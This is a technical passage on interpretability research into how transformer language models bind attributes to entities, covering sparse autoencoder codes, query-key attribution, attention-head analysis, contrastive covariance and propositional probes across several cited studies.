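A code also records how strongly each latent is active, and a model could use these strengths to store order. Suppose it represents the list "Paris, London" as 0.7 v_Paris + 0.3 v_London, and the list "London, Paris" as 0.3 v_Paris + 0.7 v_London. If the two vectors are perpendicular and the autoencoder has an accurate latent for each city, the codes are:

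| List | Paris latent | London latent | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, London | 0.7 | 0.3 | Paris, London |
| London, Paris | 0.3 | 0.7 | Paris, London |

If both orders are equally likely, the activation values provide one bit of information about the order, while the list of active latents provides none. The Paris latent is active in both orders, so its F1 score for "Paris comes first" is only 0.67. Counting it as active only above 0.5 would raise the score to 1.

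The same scheme can store who lives where if each person has the same strength as their city.

### How attention can produce weighted sums

Suppose a single attention head at a later position reads both cities and gives the first a weight of α and the second 1 − α. It multiplies everything it copies by the same matrices, so for the list "Paris, London" it adds

α v_Paris + (1 − α) v_London

With equal weights, this sum would be the same for both orders, even if the head also copied a vector for each city's place in the list. Unequal weights are enough to distinguish the two orders. Additive matrix binding, where each role has its own matrix, would normally need two heads. The model in *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* used one head for addresses and another for payloads.

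To reproduce the list, a model could output the stronger city first, then suppress it and output the other. But the stronger city isn't always the one that came first. If v_Paris is twice as long as v_London and the weights are 0.6 for the first city and 0.4 for the second, Paris is stronger in either position, at 1.2 against 0.4 when it comes first and 0.8 against 0.6 when it comes second. A reader would have to infer the order from the ratio of the strengths, which is 3 in the first case and 1.33 in the second, and the cut-off between them could be different for another pair of cities.

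### Copying a pair in order

*Order by Scale*, a 2025 workshop paper from the machine learning conference NeurIPS, studies a small transformer with attention but no MLPs, whose task is to copy two symbols in the right order. It presents evidence that the model represents the pair as a weighted sum and encodes their order in the relative size of the two weights. This differs from additive matrix binding, which Wattenberg and Viégas's analysis suggests the model might use.

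With matrix binding, swapping the symbols changes which sparse autoencoder latents are active, so the swap can be detected from which latents are on or off. With a weighted sum, the same latents can stay active while only their values change. The researchers argue that their result challenges the common view that transformer features are binary and independent of each other.

Researchers had already found a related scheme in recurrent networks. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) studied networks that read a sequence one token at a time and then repeat it. The smallest, with 48 or 64 entries in their internal state, stored each token's place in the sequence by magnitude instead of direction. In a simplified version, the first token is stored at a strength of 1, the second at 0.1 and the third at 0.01, like the digits of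 a decimal number. The paper calls these "onion representations" because each place in the sequence forms a layer at a different scale, and any single direction cuts across several layers.

Networks with 128, 512 or 1,024 entries learned a separate subspace for each position, although the paper found that these networks were also compatible with onion-based mechanisms. Networks may therefore store order by magnitude partly because they lack space.

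*Order by Scale* distinguishes its mechanism, which relies on relative magnitude, from the one in recurrent networks, which relies on absolute magnitude. The difference matters because most transformers rescale each activation to a standard size before every layer. Doubling the whole activation therefore has little effect on the next layer's input, but changing the strengths of two features from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.3 and 0.7 still alters it.

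### A latent that tracks the difference in attention

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, trained autoencoders on this copying model. The researchers looked for graded latents, whose values carry information beyond whether they are active. In one autoencoder, they found a latent whose value correlated at 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first symbol than to the second, accounting for about 65% of the variance in that difference. For 98% of the latents, the correlation was below 0.004 in absolute value.

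The other latents may still carry information about order despite their near-zero correlations. For example, a latent for one symbol might have a value equal to the weight that symbol receives. More attention to the first position then increases the latent's value when its symbol comes first and decreases it when its symbol comes second. Over a balanced set of inputs, these effects cancel, so the correlation is about zero even though the latent perfectly records the symbol's weight. A better test for such latents would compare their values for the same two symbols in both orders.

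The researchers also scaled the value of the graded latent to test whether the model uses it. Scaling swapped 49.8% of all outputs, and 77.8% of outputs when the latent was active. Scaling has no effect on a value of zero, so the two percentages imply the latent was active for about 64% of inputs. That is too many for it to represent one particular symbol, unless the model's vocabulary has only two or three symbols.

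Swaps are fairly specific evidence that the latent affects the order, because damaging the activation would be more likely to produce wrong symbols than the right ones in reverse. The evidence would be stronger if scaling other latents that are active equally often rarely caused swaps. On more than a fifth of the inputs where the latent was active, scaling it didn't swap the output, so it doesn't fully control the order.

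A single latent could track the attention difference for every pair of symbols if the head also copies position information. Let p₁ and p₂ be the vectors it copies from the first and second positions. Together they contribute

αp₁ + (1 − α)p₂ = (p₁ + p₂)/2 + (α − ½)(p₁ − p₂)

The difference in attention is α − (1 − α), which is twice the coefficient of p₁ − p₂, so a latent in the p₁ − p₂ direction would track this difference whatever the symbols were. Latent values can't be negative, so the latent would be active only when the first position received more attention. This would be consistent with its being inactive on about a third of inputs. If this explanation is right, and it is only one possibility, someone reading the code would need three values to work out the order: the strengths of the two symbols, and the value of the graded latent, which would show whether the stronger symbol came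 first.

### Analyses that discard the values

Some analyses convert latent values to on/off at the start. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) looked for matching latents in Pythia-70m, a small transformer, and Mamba-130m, a state space model. The researchers recorded every latent value above zero as "True" across 10 million tokens, then compared where latents from the two models were active together. This is a reasonable way to find latents that respond to the same words, but it would treat two latents as perfectly matched even if one were strongly active exactly where the other was weakly active.

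The set of active latents can still contain a lot of information. Bolik and colleagues report preliminary evidence from clustering ordinary text that these sets are a meaningful unit of analysis. For some structures, knowing which latents are active may be enough. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) found latents for the connections in a maze and confirmed by intervention that they affect the model's behaviour. A maze is a set of connections in no particular order, so a list of the active connection latents can describe it completely.

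Labels based only on a latent's strongest examples can also be incomplete or wrong. In the two-city example, the Paris latent is strongest in texts that mention Paris first. Someone who looks only at those texts might label it "Paris", which omits the order, or "Paris comes first", which is false whenever the latent is at 0.3. Examples from several ranges of values would show that the latent is active in both orders.

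Several studies have found latents in language models that are active on more than 10%, or even 50%, of tokens, and it was unclear whether these were artefacts of training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that they reflect real features, including a token's position. If a latent is always active, all of its information is in its value. A researcher who dismissed very frequently active latents as uninformative and removed them from an analysis of the copying model might discard the graded latent too.

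Steering can go wrong for the same reason. Raising the London feature from 0.3 to 1 in the list "Paris, London" to emphasise London would also make it stronger than the Paris feature. The model might then treat London as the first item.

### How the autoencoder changes the ratio

Even a researcher who keeps the values may not have the right ones. With perpendicular dictionary vectors, an L1 penalty of λ lowers each latent value by λ/2, but not below zero. For true strengths of 0.7 and 0.3, this gives:

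| λ | Paris | London | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | none |

The stronger city remains stronger and the difference stays at 0.4, but the ratio changes by an amount that depends on the original strengths. If both strengths were half as large, 0.35 and 0.15, a penalty of 0.2 would reduce them to 0.25 and 0.05, a ratio of 5 instead of 3. A cut-off based on the ratio could then give the wrong order. In the last row, an on/off reading distinguishes the two lists only because the second city has disappeared from the code.

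A TopK autoencoder doesn't shrink the values in this way, but it may drop the weaker item. Overlap between dictionary vectors can also change the ratio. If the vectors for Paris and London have an inner product of 0.2, and the encoder takes the inner product of the activation with each, the values are 0.76 and 0.44, and the ratio falls from 2.3 to 1.7.

A trained encoder can correct for some of this overlap. But it applies one fixed rule to every activation, whereas older sparse coding methods search for the best values for each activation. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* reports a systematic gap between the two approaches. A partial remedy is to keep the autoencoder's list of active latents and recalculate their values by least squares, which finds the weighted sum closest to the activation. If both latents are on the list, this recovers exactly 0.7 and 0.3 in the examples above.

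Some autoencoders also rescale the activation before encoding it. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a study of models that control robots, subtracts a learned vector and the average of the entries from each activation, then divides the result by its length before applying TopK. If we ignore the subtractions, dividing by the length turns 0.7 and 0.3 into about 0.92 and 0.39, which keeps their ratio at about 2.3. Pairings encoded in relative magnitudes can therefore be preserved, but pairings encoded in the absolute size of the whole activation are lost.

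### Longer lists

Strengths become harder to tell apart as a list gets longer. Suppose the weights add up to 1 and decrease in equal steps, with the last weight equal to one step. For two items, they are 2/3 and 1/3. For five items, neighbouring weights differ by 1/15, or about 0.07, and for ten items by 1/55, or about 0.02. Interference from other features could easily reverse the order of two neighbours. An L1 penalty of 0.2 would remove one item from the list of five and five items from the list of ten.

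Repeated items can also make different lists indistinguishable. With three items, the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so the list "Paris, London, Paris" gives Paris a total strength of 2/3 and London 1/3, the same as the list "Paris, London". Making each weight a tenth of the one before would avoid this, but the tenth item would then have a billionth of the first one's strength.

A model might also use a feature's strength to represent degree, with "rather tall" as a weaker activation of the feature for "tall". If Alice is rather tall and Bob is very tall, this difference could disrupt a scheme that matches people with attributes by equal strength. Both the model and anyone interpreting its activations would have to separate the effect of order from the effect of degree.

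### Evidence from language models

Both workshop papers study a toy model, and *Order by Scale* leaves the search for the same mechanism in language models to future work. Researchers could start with latents that are often active together. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found that most latents in language models are independent, but a small fraction form clusters whose members occur together more often than expected by chance. Two latents can share a cluster without the ratio of their activations meaning anything. Researchers would then have to check whether the ratio changes when two items in a text swap places, and whether changing only the ratio makes the model swap them in its answer.

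Most of the existing evidence suggests that language models bind attributes to entities through directions rather than through how strongly a feature is active. Feng and Steinhardt could swap two countries' binding IDs by adding and subtracting the same vector, whichever countries the text mentioned. That fits a separate ID direction better than a change in the strength of each country's own feature. The countries were also at different positions, so the model didn't have to store their order in a single weighted sum. The slots for the current and previous entity share a position, but they differ in direction.

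## Explaining attention by pairs of features

If a language model marks Alice and her city with matching directions, the match only matters once an attention head compares them. The head does this in the query-key score, which depends on both positions. The latents at one position can't explain the score on their own, but pairs of latents, one from each position, might.

### Multiplying out the score

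An activation is its reconstruction plus the error term e:

x = Σₐ zₐDₐ + c + e

Here zₐ and Dₐ are the value and dictionary vector of latent a, and c is the decoder's constant. We can put this sum in place of both activations in the score, xᵢᵀMxⱼ/√d, and multiply out:

score(i, j) = Σₐ Σ_b zₐ(i) z_b(j) wₐ_b + terms that contain a constant or an error

wₐ_b = DₐᵀMD_b / √d

The weight wₐ_b depends only on the head and the two latents, and the text affects only the latent values. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) call this expansion query-key attribution. Their method calculates every term, sorts the terms by size and shows each latent with its description. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the same expansion without the error terms, so it describes the score that the reconstructions would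 produce, which may differ from the real score.

Suppose the text about Alice and Bob continues "Alice lives in the city of", and a head at the last position compares "Paris" with "London". The last position has the latents "about Alice" with value 2 and "city comes next" with value 1. Both cities have a "city" latent with value 2. "Paris" also has "said of Alice" and "London" has "said of Bob", each with value 1. With some invented weights, the terms are:

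| Query latent and key latent | Weight | At "Paris" | At "London" |
|---|---|---|---|
| city comes next, city | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| about Alice, city | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| city comes next, said of Alice or Bob | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about Alice, said of Alice | 1.5 | 3 | – |
| about Alice, said of Bob | −0.5 | – | −1 |
| Total | | 5.4 | 1.4 |

If the remaining terms are equal and there are no other positions, "Paris" gets 98% of the attention. The "city" latents add equally to both scores, so the difference of 4 comes entirely from the pairs that involve Alice and Bob. These pairs show that the head attends mostly to "Paris" because the text linked that city to Alice.

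Any term with the key's constant is the same at every key position, apart from the effects of normalisation, so it cancels when the head turns scores into weights. A term that pairs the query's constant with a key latent doesn't cancel, so it makes the head attend more to positions where that latent is active, whatever the query contains.

### Head loadings

Kamath and colleagues developed the method to fill a gap in attribution graphs, which show the features active on one prompt and how much each contributes to later ones. Earlier graphs used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. To keep the contributions linear, the researchers froze each head's attention weights, treating them as fixed numbers.

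With frozen attention, a graph for the Alice prompt could show that the "Paris" feature at position 4 led to the answer "Paris". It couldn't show why the head had attended to position 4 rather than position 9, which is the part of the computation that depends on who lives where. The graph also summed over all the heads, so it didn't show which heads had carried the information.

Head loadings supply the missing link between an edge and its heads. For a source latent s at position j and a target latent t at position i in the next layer, the loading of head h is

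z_s z_t (D_tᵀO_hV_hD_s) · attention_h(i, j)

V_h is the head's value matrix, and O_h is the matrix that writes the head's output to the residual stream. The product in brackets measures how strongly the head maps the source's direction to the target's. A researcher can find the heads with the largest loadings on an edge and then use query-key attribution to see why those heads attended where they did.

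This only works if each edge crosses a single attention layer, because the number of paths through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers in between. Kamath and colleagues therefore use autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and calculate edges only between neighbouring layers. The drawback is that contributions through the MLPs are no longer linear, so an explanation may hold only for the prompt being analysed.

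### Aunt Sally and Aunt Mary Sue

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The old graph had a strong edge from "Sally" in the prompt to the answer "Sally", which is accurate but explains little.

Using the new method, Kamath and colleagues found that attention heads work in two steps here. At the first "Sally", a group of heads attends to the previous word, mainly because a "first name" feature in the query interacts with a "title preceding name" feature in the key. These heads turn the "Aunt" feature into a "last token was Aunt" feature, which looks like an echo feature. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend back to "Sally". Their attention scores come partly from a general search for names and partly from a search for names of aunts and uncles.

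To test this, the researchers selected the heads with high loadings between the two positions, about 3% to 10% of all heads. They removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" from the keys of these heads, without changing what the heads would copy. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. When they also froze the attention of the other heads, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads. They suspect that without this freezing, later heads compensate for the changed ones.

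After the intervention, "Sally" was still there to copy, but the heads could no longer find it. The prompt mentions only one aunt, so a feature for aunts in general is enough to find her name. A text with Aunt Sally in Paris and Aunt Mary in London would be a harder test, because the same feature would be active for both women. Kamath and colleagues also left open how the model would use position to prefer the most recent of several names.

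A second prompt replaces Sally with "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". "Mary" in the query interacts with "token after 'Mary'" in the key, and "name of aunt/uncle" in the query separately interacts with "name of aunt/uncle" in the key. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", contribute little.

This means the head makes at least two independent comparisons. If it made only one, each term would be a query number times a key number, so two large matching terms would imply that at least one mixed term is large too. Independent comparisons help with binding because a head can use them to look for a combination. Suppose a question asks where Alice lives, and a match on the person and a match on the relation each add 3 to the score. Alice's home then scores 6, while her birthplace and Bob's home each score 3. The head gives about 91%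 of its attention to the right fact, even though no latent stands for "Alice's home".

### Choosing and checking answers

In another example, the model chooses between 1776, 1945 and 1865 as the year the Second World War ended, and correctly answers "B". The old graph traced the answer to the letter "B" in the prompt but not to anything that made B the right option.

Query-key attribution revealed "correct answer" features at the tokens of the right option. The heads that select the answer tend to attend to these features in every context, through the query's constant term, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues then weakened the features at option B, and in some runs also added them to option A or C. They report that the model's answer changed in ways that supported this explanation.

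The finding fits Feng and Steinhardt's evidence that the activations at an option's text contain its letter or an equivalent, which a head that finds the right option can copy. It remains unclear how the model identifies 1945 as correct, because error terms obscured most of the input to the "correct answer" features from other positions.

The same features can be present without determining the answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an experiment with 129 two-option questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When a statement of harmful intent came first, accuracy fell to 48.1%, although the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases. Someone who read only the latents at the two options would therefore have expected the model to answer correctly nearly every time. A competing pair of features, one in the query related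 to refusal and one in the key related to harm, lowered the heads' attention scores. Intervening on the query side of this pair brought accuracy back to 93%.

The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* raises a serious objection to treating "correct answer" features as the main mechanism. If the options come before the question, the model processes them before it has the information needed to identify the correct one. The post tested three combinations of Llama 3 models and question types, each with at least 90% accuracy in both orders. The heads that contributed most to the answer were almost the same whether the question came first or last.

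That makes it unlikely that these heads depend entirely on "correct answer" features. But the same head can attend to an option through different pairs of features, and a list of heads doesn't show which pairs produced the attention scores. When the question comes first, the key could contain a "correct answer" feature. When the options come first, the query could contain the answer itself, and the head could match it to an option's key. Query-key attribution on both versions would be a good way to identify the pairs involved.

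Sometimes the pairing appears only when an attention head compares two activations. When asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, the model compares the color word with "banana" using what Kamath and colleagues call concordance and discordance heads. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the score in concordance heads and lowers it in discordance heads, while "red" and "banana" does the reverse. When they added a "red" feature and reduced a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads, the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

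The fact that bananas are yellow is therefore stored at least partly in the heads' weights, and neither code needs a latent for it. Alice's city can't be stored there if the model first learns it from the prompt. Reading a prompt doesn't change the weights, so the activations have to carry some kind of label.

### What the list of pairs can miss

Query-key attribution recovers relations between positions that separate lists of latents leave out, but it uses the same dictionaries. If the dictionary in the earlier example had no latents for "said of Alice" and "said of Bob", the scores of 5.4 and 1.4 would stay the same, but the contributions of 3 and −1 would move to terms that pair "about Alice" with the key's error. The largest readable term would then be "city comes next" with "city", which is equally large for both cities and so doesn't explain why one scores higher than the other.

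The method at least shows that something is missing, unlike a list of active latents. Researchers should therefore report how much of the score comes from error terms, and preferably how much error terms contribute to the difference in score between the right position and its closest competitor. In this example, they would account for the entire difference. An average over many scores could hide this, because most of a score may be unrelated to the pairing.

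Comparing positions also helps with a second limitation. The method explains individual scores, but a head's attention to a position depends on how that position's score compares with the others. If "London" scored 6.4 instead of 1.4, "Paris" would get only about 27% of the attention, even though none of the terms in its own score had changed. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for every position, including the negative terms, but they have no automatic way to identify which competing positions matter.

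Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. The matrix M then depends on the distance between the two tokens. The score for any two positions can still be multiplied out, but a pair of latents no longer has one fixed weight per head. Two latents might match strongly when three tokens apart and weakly when thirty apart. The effect of distance is part of the weights rather than a feature in the activations, so it has no label.

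The number of terms is also a practical problem. With 300 active latents at each position, a single score in one head has 90,000 pairs. Sorting them by size makes the list readable, but many small terms could add up to more than the few at the top. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* describes an attempt to learn a mask that removes the pairs a head doesn't need to reproduce its attention pattern. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* looks for low-rank subspaces in which queries and keys match, so it doesn't need a list of latents.

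### Autoencoders on attention outputs

Another approach is to train a sparse autoencoder on attention outputs. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) did this by joining the outputs of all heads in a layer into one vector. Each section of a dictionary vector belongs to one head, and the norm of that section indicates how much the head contributes to the latent. In GPT-2 Small, about 80% of a random sample of latents were interpretable. Many represented predictions such as "'board' comes next because it followed this word earlier".

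They applied these autoencoders to the task Makelov and colleagues used, with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". They wanted to know exactly what GPT-2 records about the position of the repeated name. Three latents in the model's sixth layer noticeably affected the answer. They were active at the second "John" and seemed to show whether the first "John" had come before or after the word "and".

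Kissane and colleagues tested this idea without the autoencoder. At the repeated name, they replaced the outputs of two attention layers with those from a different sentence. That sentence had other names, extra text at the start and more text between the two mentions, but the repeated name was on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its preference for the right name, on a scale where 0% is the result of zeroing the outputs. It kept 43% when the other sentence differed only in having "alongside" instead of "and".

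The 93% result alone doesn't distinguish "after 'and'" from "second name in the sentence", since both stayed the same. The result for "alongside" separates them because the names stayed in the same order. But the remaining 43% may come from other signals, and "alongside" may also change how the model processes the sentence in general. For binding research, this means that what looks like a position in a list may be a position relative to a particular word, and experiments that always use the same sentence structure can't distinguish the two.

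The paper acknowledges that the method shows what the heads output but not why they attended where they did. An attention-output autoencoder might have a latent for "Paris, copied from earlier" without showing that the head attended to Paris because of Alice.

### Multi-token transcoders

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, describe a dictionary that covers both ends of the movement. A multi-token transcoder has an encoder at the source position and a decoder at the destination. In between, each latent f has its own attention pattern, which is a weighted combination of the patterns of the model's heads:

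A_f(i, j) = Σ_h u_f,h · attention_h(i, j)

The transcoder multiplies the latent's value at each source position j by A_f(i, j), adds up the results, and uses the sum as the latent's value at position i. A reader can therefore see where information came from as well as where it went. For example, a latent that carried "Paris" from position 4 to the last position would show position 4 as the source, which an ordinary code for the last position doesn't.

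Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 latents on a model with 18 layers. When they restricted each latent to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active latents to reach the same accuracy. They take this as moderate evidence that the model spreads some attention features over several heads. If so, explaining one head at a time could miss a comparison that the heads make jointly. They ask readers to treat these results as preliminary, like experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

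Multi-token transcoders take the attention patterns from the original model, so they don't explain those patterns either. To address this, the team tried to learn matched pairs of query and key features. Each query feature interacts only with its partner, so the attention score is a sum of one product per pair. They couldn't reproduce the attention patterns accurately with a small number of active pairs. About a thousand features for repeating earlier text accounted for nearly all the accuracy they achieved, and adding more features barely improved it.

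Jermyn and colleagues suspect that a reasonable number of one-dimensional features may not be enough. This would make sense for binding IDs, because if they fill a continuous subspace, comparing two of them requires several products at once, none of which has to be meaningful by itself.

Tools of this kind are also becoming available for open models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* reports that the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University added interpretable attention units to attribution graphs for the small model Qwen3-1.7B.

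### How heads behave on ordinary text

A description of a head based on one prompt may not hold on others. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool that combines browsing a head's attention across many texts with query-key attribution for individual examples. They used it to re-examine a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that selects multiple-choice answers.

None of the texts that activated this head most strongly were multiple-choice questions. In the examples Luger and colleagues examined, the key had a feature marking some content as relevant, and the query had a feature indicating that the model was about to produce that content. The "correct answer" feature was nearly perpendicular to other relevance features in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix mapped them close together. This could reconcile "correct answer" features with the Llama experiments, since one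 head could select options using whichever marker of relevance is present. However, Luger and colleagues studied only a handful of examples and aren't fully convinced that the head has a single function.

Another head shows that strong attention between two words isn't a reliable sign that the things they name belong together. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities and claimed that all were in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. The average cosine similarity between countries and their own cities was 0.17 in the residual stream, but −0.47 after the head's query and key matrices were applied.

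The tokens can also be misleading. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. Query-key attribution found a Zambia feature at "a", which an earlier head had copied there from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries substituted instead, the median attention was 0.27, so the head does more than check whether two countries differ. An analysis that looked for information about Zambia only at words related to Zambia would have missed this interaction.

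Luger and colleagues note that they examined one query and one key at a time. This method wouldn't reveal a rule such as "attend to A if it's there, and otherwise to B", which a head could follow by giving A a higher score than B. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models use the order of groups when a name or pointer has no match, which could involve a rule like this.

### Codes that take earlier text into account

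Even if attention analysis finds the right pairs of latents, the dictionary may make them hard to recognise. An ordinary sparse autoencoder treats each position separately. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that its loss is equivalent to assuming that codes at different positions are independent and that the number of active latents follows the same distribution throughout the text.

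Neither assumption fits the activations of the two language models studied. The preceding 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of an activation's variance, and activations became more complex as the text went on. An autoencoder with a fixed number of active latents may therefore have too few later in a text, when there are more people and facts to track.

An autoencoder can find related latents at "Alice" and "Paris" despite the assumption of independence. If the activations contain a "first pair" direction at both words, one latent can represent it. But nothing in the loss encourages the autoencoder to relate the two words. If the model uses different vectors for the two halves of a match, as Feng and Steinhardt's account allows, the latents need not show that the halves belong together.

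Lubana and colleagues propose a different dictionary, called a Temporal Feature Analyzer. It reconstructs each activation from two codes:

x ≈ D(z_pred + z_new)

An attention operation predicts z_pred from earlier activations, and a sparse code, z_new, describes what remains. The method was trained on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B and explained between 73% and 79% of the variance on stories, web text and computer code, about as much as standard autoencoders.

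The predictable part captured relations between words that standard codes missed. In "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb, but most readers first take "the old man" as a phrase. Grouping the words by how similar their predictable codes were gave the correct structure, while grouping them by standard codes gave the misleading one. In stories, words from the same event had similar predictable codes.

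It's less clear that this would help with Alice and Bob, who may well appear in the same event. Lubana and colleagues didn't test whether attributes could be matched to the right person. The predictable code is also a weighted combination of information from earlier positions, so if it adds up the features for Alice, Paris, Bob and London, it can lose the pairing as any other sum can. The attention weights behind the prediction might preserve more of the pairing, but a reader would again have to explain why those weights are high for one position and low for another.

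## Reading out whole statements through a binding subspace

Query-key attribution can show that a head matched Paris with Alice only if the dictionary has latents for both sides of the match. Researchers can also look for the match directly in the head's queries and keys. If the head compares labels at two positions, these should contain a few directions in which the labels agree for Alice and Paris but not for Alice and London.

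### Contrastive covariance

Lee, Belinkov, Viégas and Wattenberg present a way to find these directions in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. Suppose we want to know how a head compares the order of people and cities in a list. We collect many queries q, each asking about one person, and pair each query with two keys. The key k⁺ comes from the city with the same place in the order as the person, and k⁻ comes from a city with a different place. We then compute

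C⁺ = average of q k⁺ᵀ

C⁻ = average of q k⁻ᵀ

ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻ = UΣVᵀ

Each q kᵀ is an outer product. The last step, a singular value decomposition, splits ΔC into pairs of directions. Each pair has one direction in the queries (a column of U), one in the keys (a column of V), and a strength given by Σ. The estimated rank is the number of pairs needed to account for 99% of the sum of ΔC's squared entries. It estimates how many dimensions the head uses for this comparison.

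The subtraction removes whatever the two conditions share. If each key is the sum of an order part o and a name part n, and n is the same in both conditions, then

ΔC = average of q (o⁺ − o⁻)ᵀ

The query's name part also averages out if names and order are unrelated in the data. This leaves only the relation between the order information in the queries and the order information in the keys.

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on a single attention head, using a task they had designed. The head received 16 items, each with a payload and two hidden variables, and a query containing the hidden variables of one item. It had to return that item's payload. The method recovered the rank of both variables as long as the head's 8 or 16 dimensions had room for both. Swapping two items' coordinates in both recovered subspaces moved all the attention from one item to the other, while swaps in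 random subspaces of the same size moved much less.

If the variables didn't fit, the head stored them in superposition, and the method no longer recovered the correct ranks. Even when there was enough room, the head often split a variable into several independent features, so the subspace matched the researchers' definition of a feature but not the units the head used.

### Which box is the jam in?

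The researchers then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B. Each prompt described nine objects in nine labelled boxes and included a question about which box held one of them, such as the jam. Nine heads attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time. The queries came from the last token and the keys from the box labels.

To find the order subspace, they compared the correct box with the other boxes in the same prompt. To find the lexical subspace, they replaced "jam" with another object, such as "pen", in a copy of each prompt and compared the same box in the two versions. The box's place in the order stayed the same, and only the object differed.

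The order subspace usually had two or three dimensions and the lexical subspace nine or ten, out of 128 in each head. These counts levelled off as the number of objects increased. The two subspaces correspond to the positional and lexical retrieval that Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found by patching, but the new method also locates the information within individual heads.

In 1,000 new prompts, the researchers swapped the correct box's coordinates with those of another box. Swapping only the order or only the lexical coordinates moved some of the attention to the other box. Swapping both moved most of it. Swaps in random subspaces had a negligible effect. The paper also reports results for Qwen 3-4B.

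The comparison for order isn't perfectly controlled, because the correct box differs from the others in its object as well as its place. But every prompt used to find the order subspace asked about the same object. If queries and keys are sums of an order part and an object part, the difference in objects can add at most one direction to ΔC. That direction would be specific to the object in those prompts, and the interventions asked about different objects.

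The method can also divide up an attention score. The researchers split the query into an order part, a lexical part and a remainder:

q = q_order + q_lexical + q_rest

The inner product of each part with a key gives that part's contribution to the score. In the paper's example, the lexical part contributed more than the order part, and some of the score remained unexplained. The order part also added to the score of a wrong box, a mistake that might not have shown up in the final attention weights. The paper gives no average over many prompts, so it's unclear what share of the scores the two subspaces usually explain. The shares also depend on which part the method removes first. It removes the order part first, so any overlap between the subspaces counts towards that part.

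### Propositional probes

A matching subspace shows why a head attended to a word, but it isn't yet a statement such as LivesIn(Alice, Paris). Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, produced statements of this kind from the activations of Tulu-2-13B, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2. Their method has three steps:

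1. A probe for names goes through every position in the text and returns the names it finds.
2. Separate probes do the same for countries, occupations and foods.
3. For each country, occupation or food, the method picks the name whose activation has the highest binding similarity to it.

Each probe has one vector for every value it can return. In the country probe, the vector for Peru is the average activation for Peru minus the average for all countries. At each position, the probe returns the country whose vector has the largest inner product with the activation, or nothing if every inner product is below a threshold. Because separate probes find names and countries, the researchers don't need a probe for every combination of the two.

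The method infers the relation from the kind of attribute, so every country produces a LivesIn statement. This works for the paper's texts, which give each person one country, but if a text said where Alice was born, the method would report that she lives there. The third step also always picks a name, so the method would assign a country to one of the two people even if it had nothing to do with either.

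### Estimating the binding subspace

Measuring binding similarity requires finding the subspace that contains binding IDs. Feng and Steinhardt's earlier work estimated the differences between particular IDs, but not the whole subspace or how the IDs of names relate to those of attributes. Feng and colleagues found the subspace by removing the IDs and testing which changes to the activations restored the pairing of names with attributes.

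They started with texts about two people and moved the IDs of both names to their midpoint, and likewise the IDs of both countries. The model could no longer tell who lived where, so the average probability it gave to the right country should fall to 0.5. They then considered adding a vector x to the first name and subtracting it from the second, and doing the same to the countries with a vector y. Changing only the names doesn't help, because the countries still have identical IDs. The model's answers improve only if x and y match. For small changes, the average probability of the right answer is roughly

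F(x, y) ≈ ½ + xᵀHy

The matrix H contains the second derivatives of F, each with respect to one entry of x and one of y, so the researchers could calculate it from the model. A singular value decomposition, H = USVᵀ, then gives the strongest matching directions. They kept the top 50 of 5,120 and defined the binding similarity of the activations at positions s and t as

d(s, t) = x_sᵀ U S² Uᵀ x_t

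Fitting a matrix to labelled examples of matching names and countries would be simpler, but that matrix could only capture IDs that occur in the examples, whereas H describes how the model responds to changes in any direction.

The advantage showed in texts about three people. The researchers had calculated H from texts about two people, but swapping two people's coordinates in the subspace swapped their countries even when one of them was the third person. A subspace trained by gradient descent to make swaps work in two-person texts failed to swap the second and third person.

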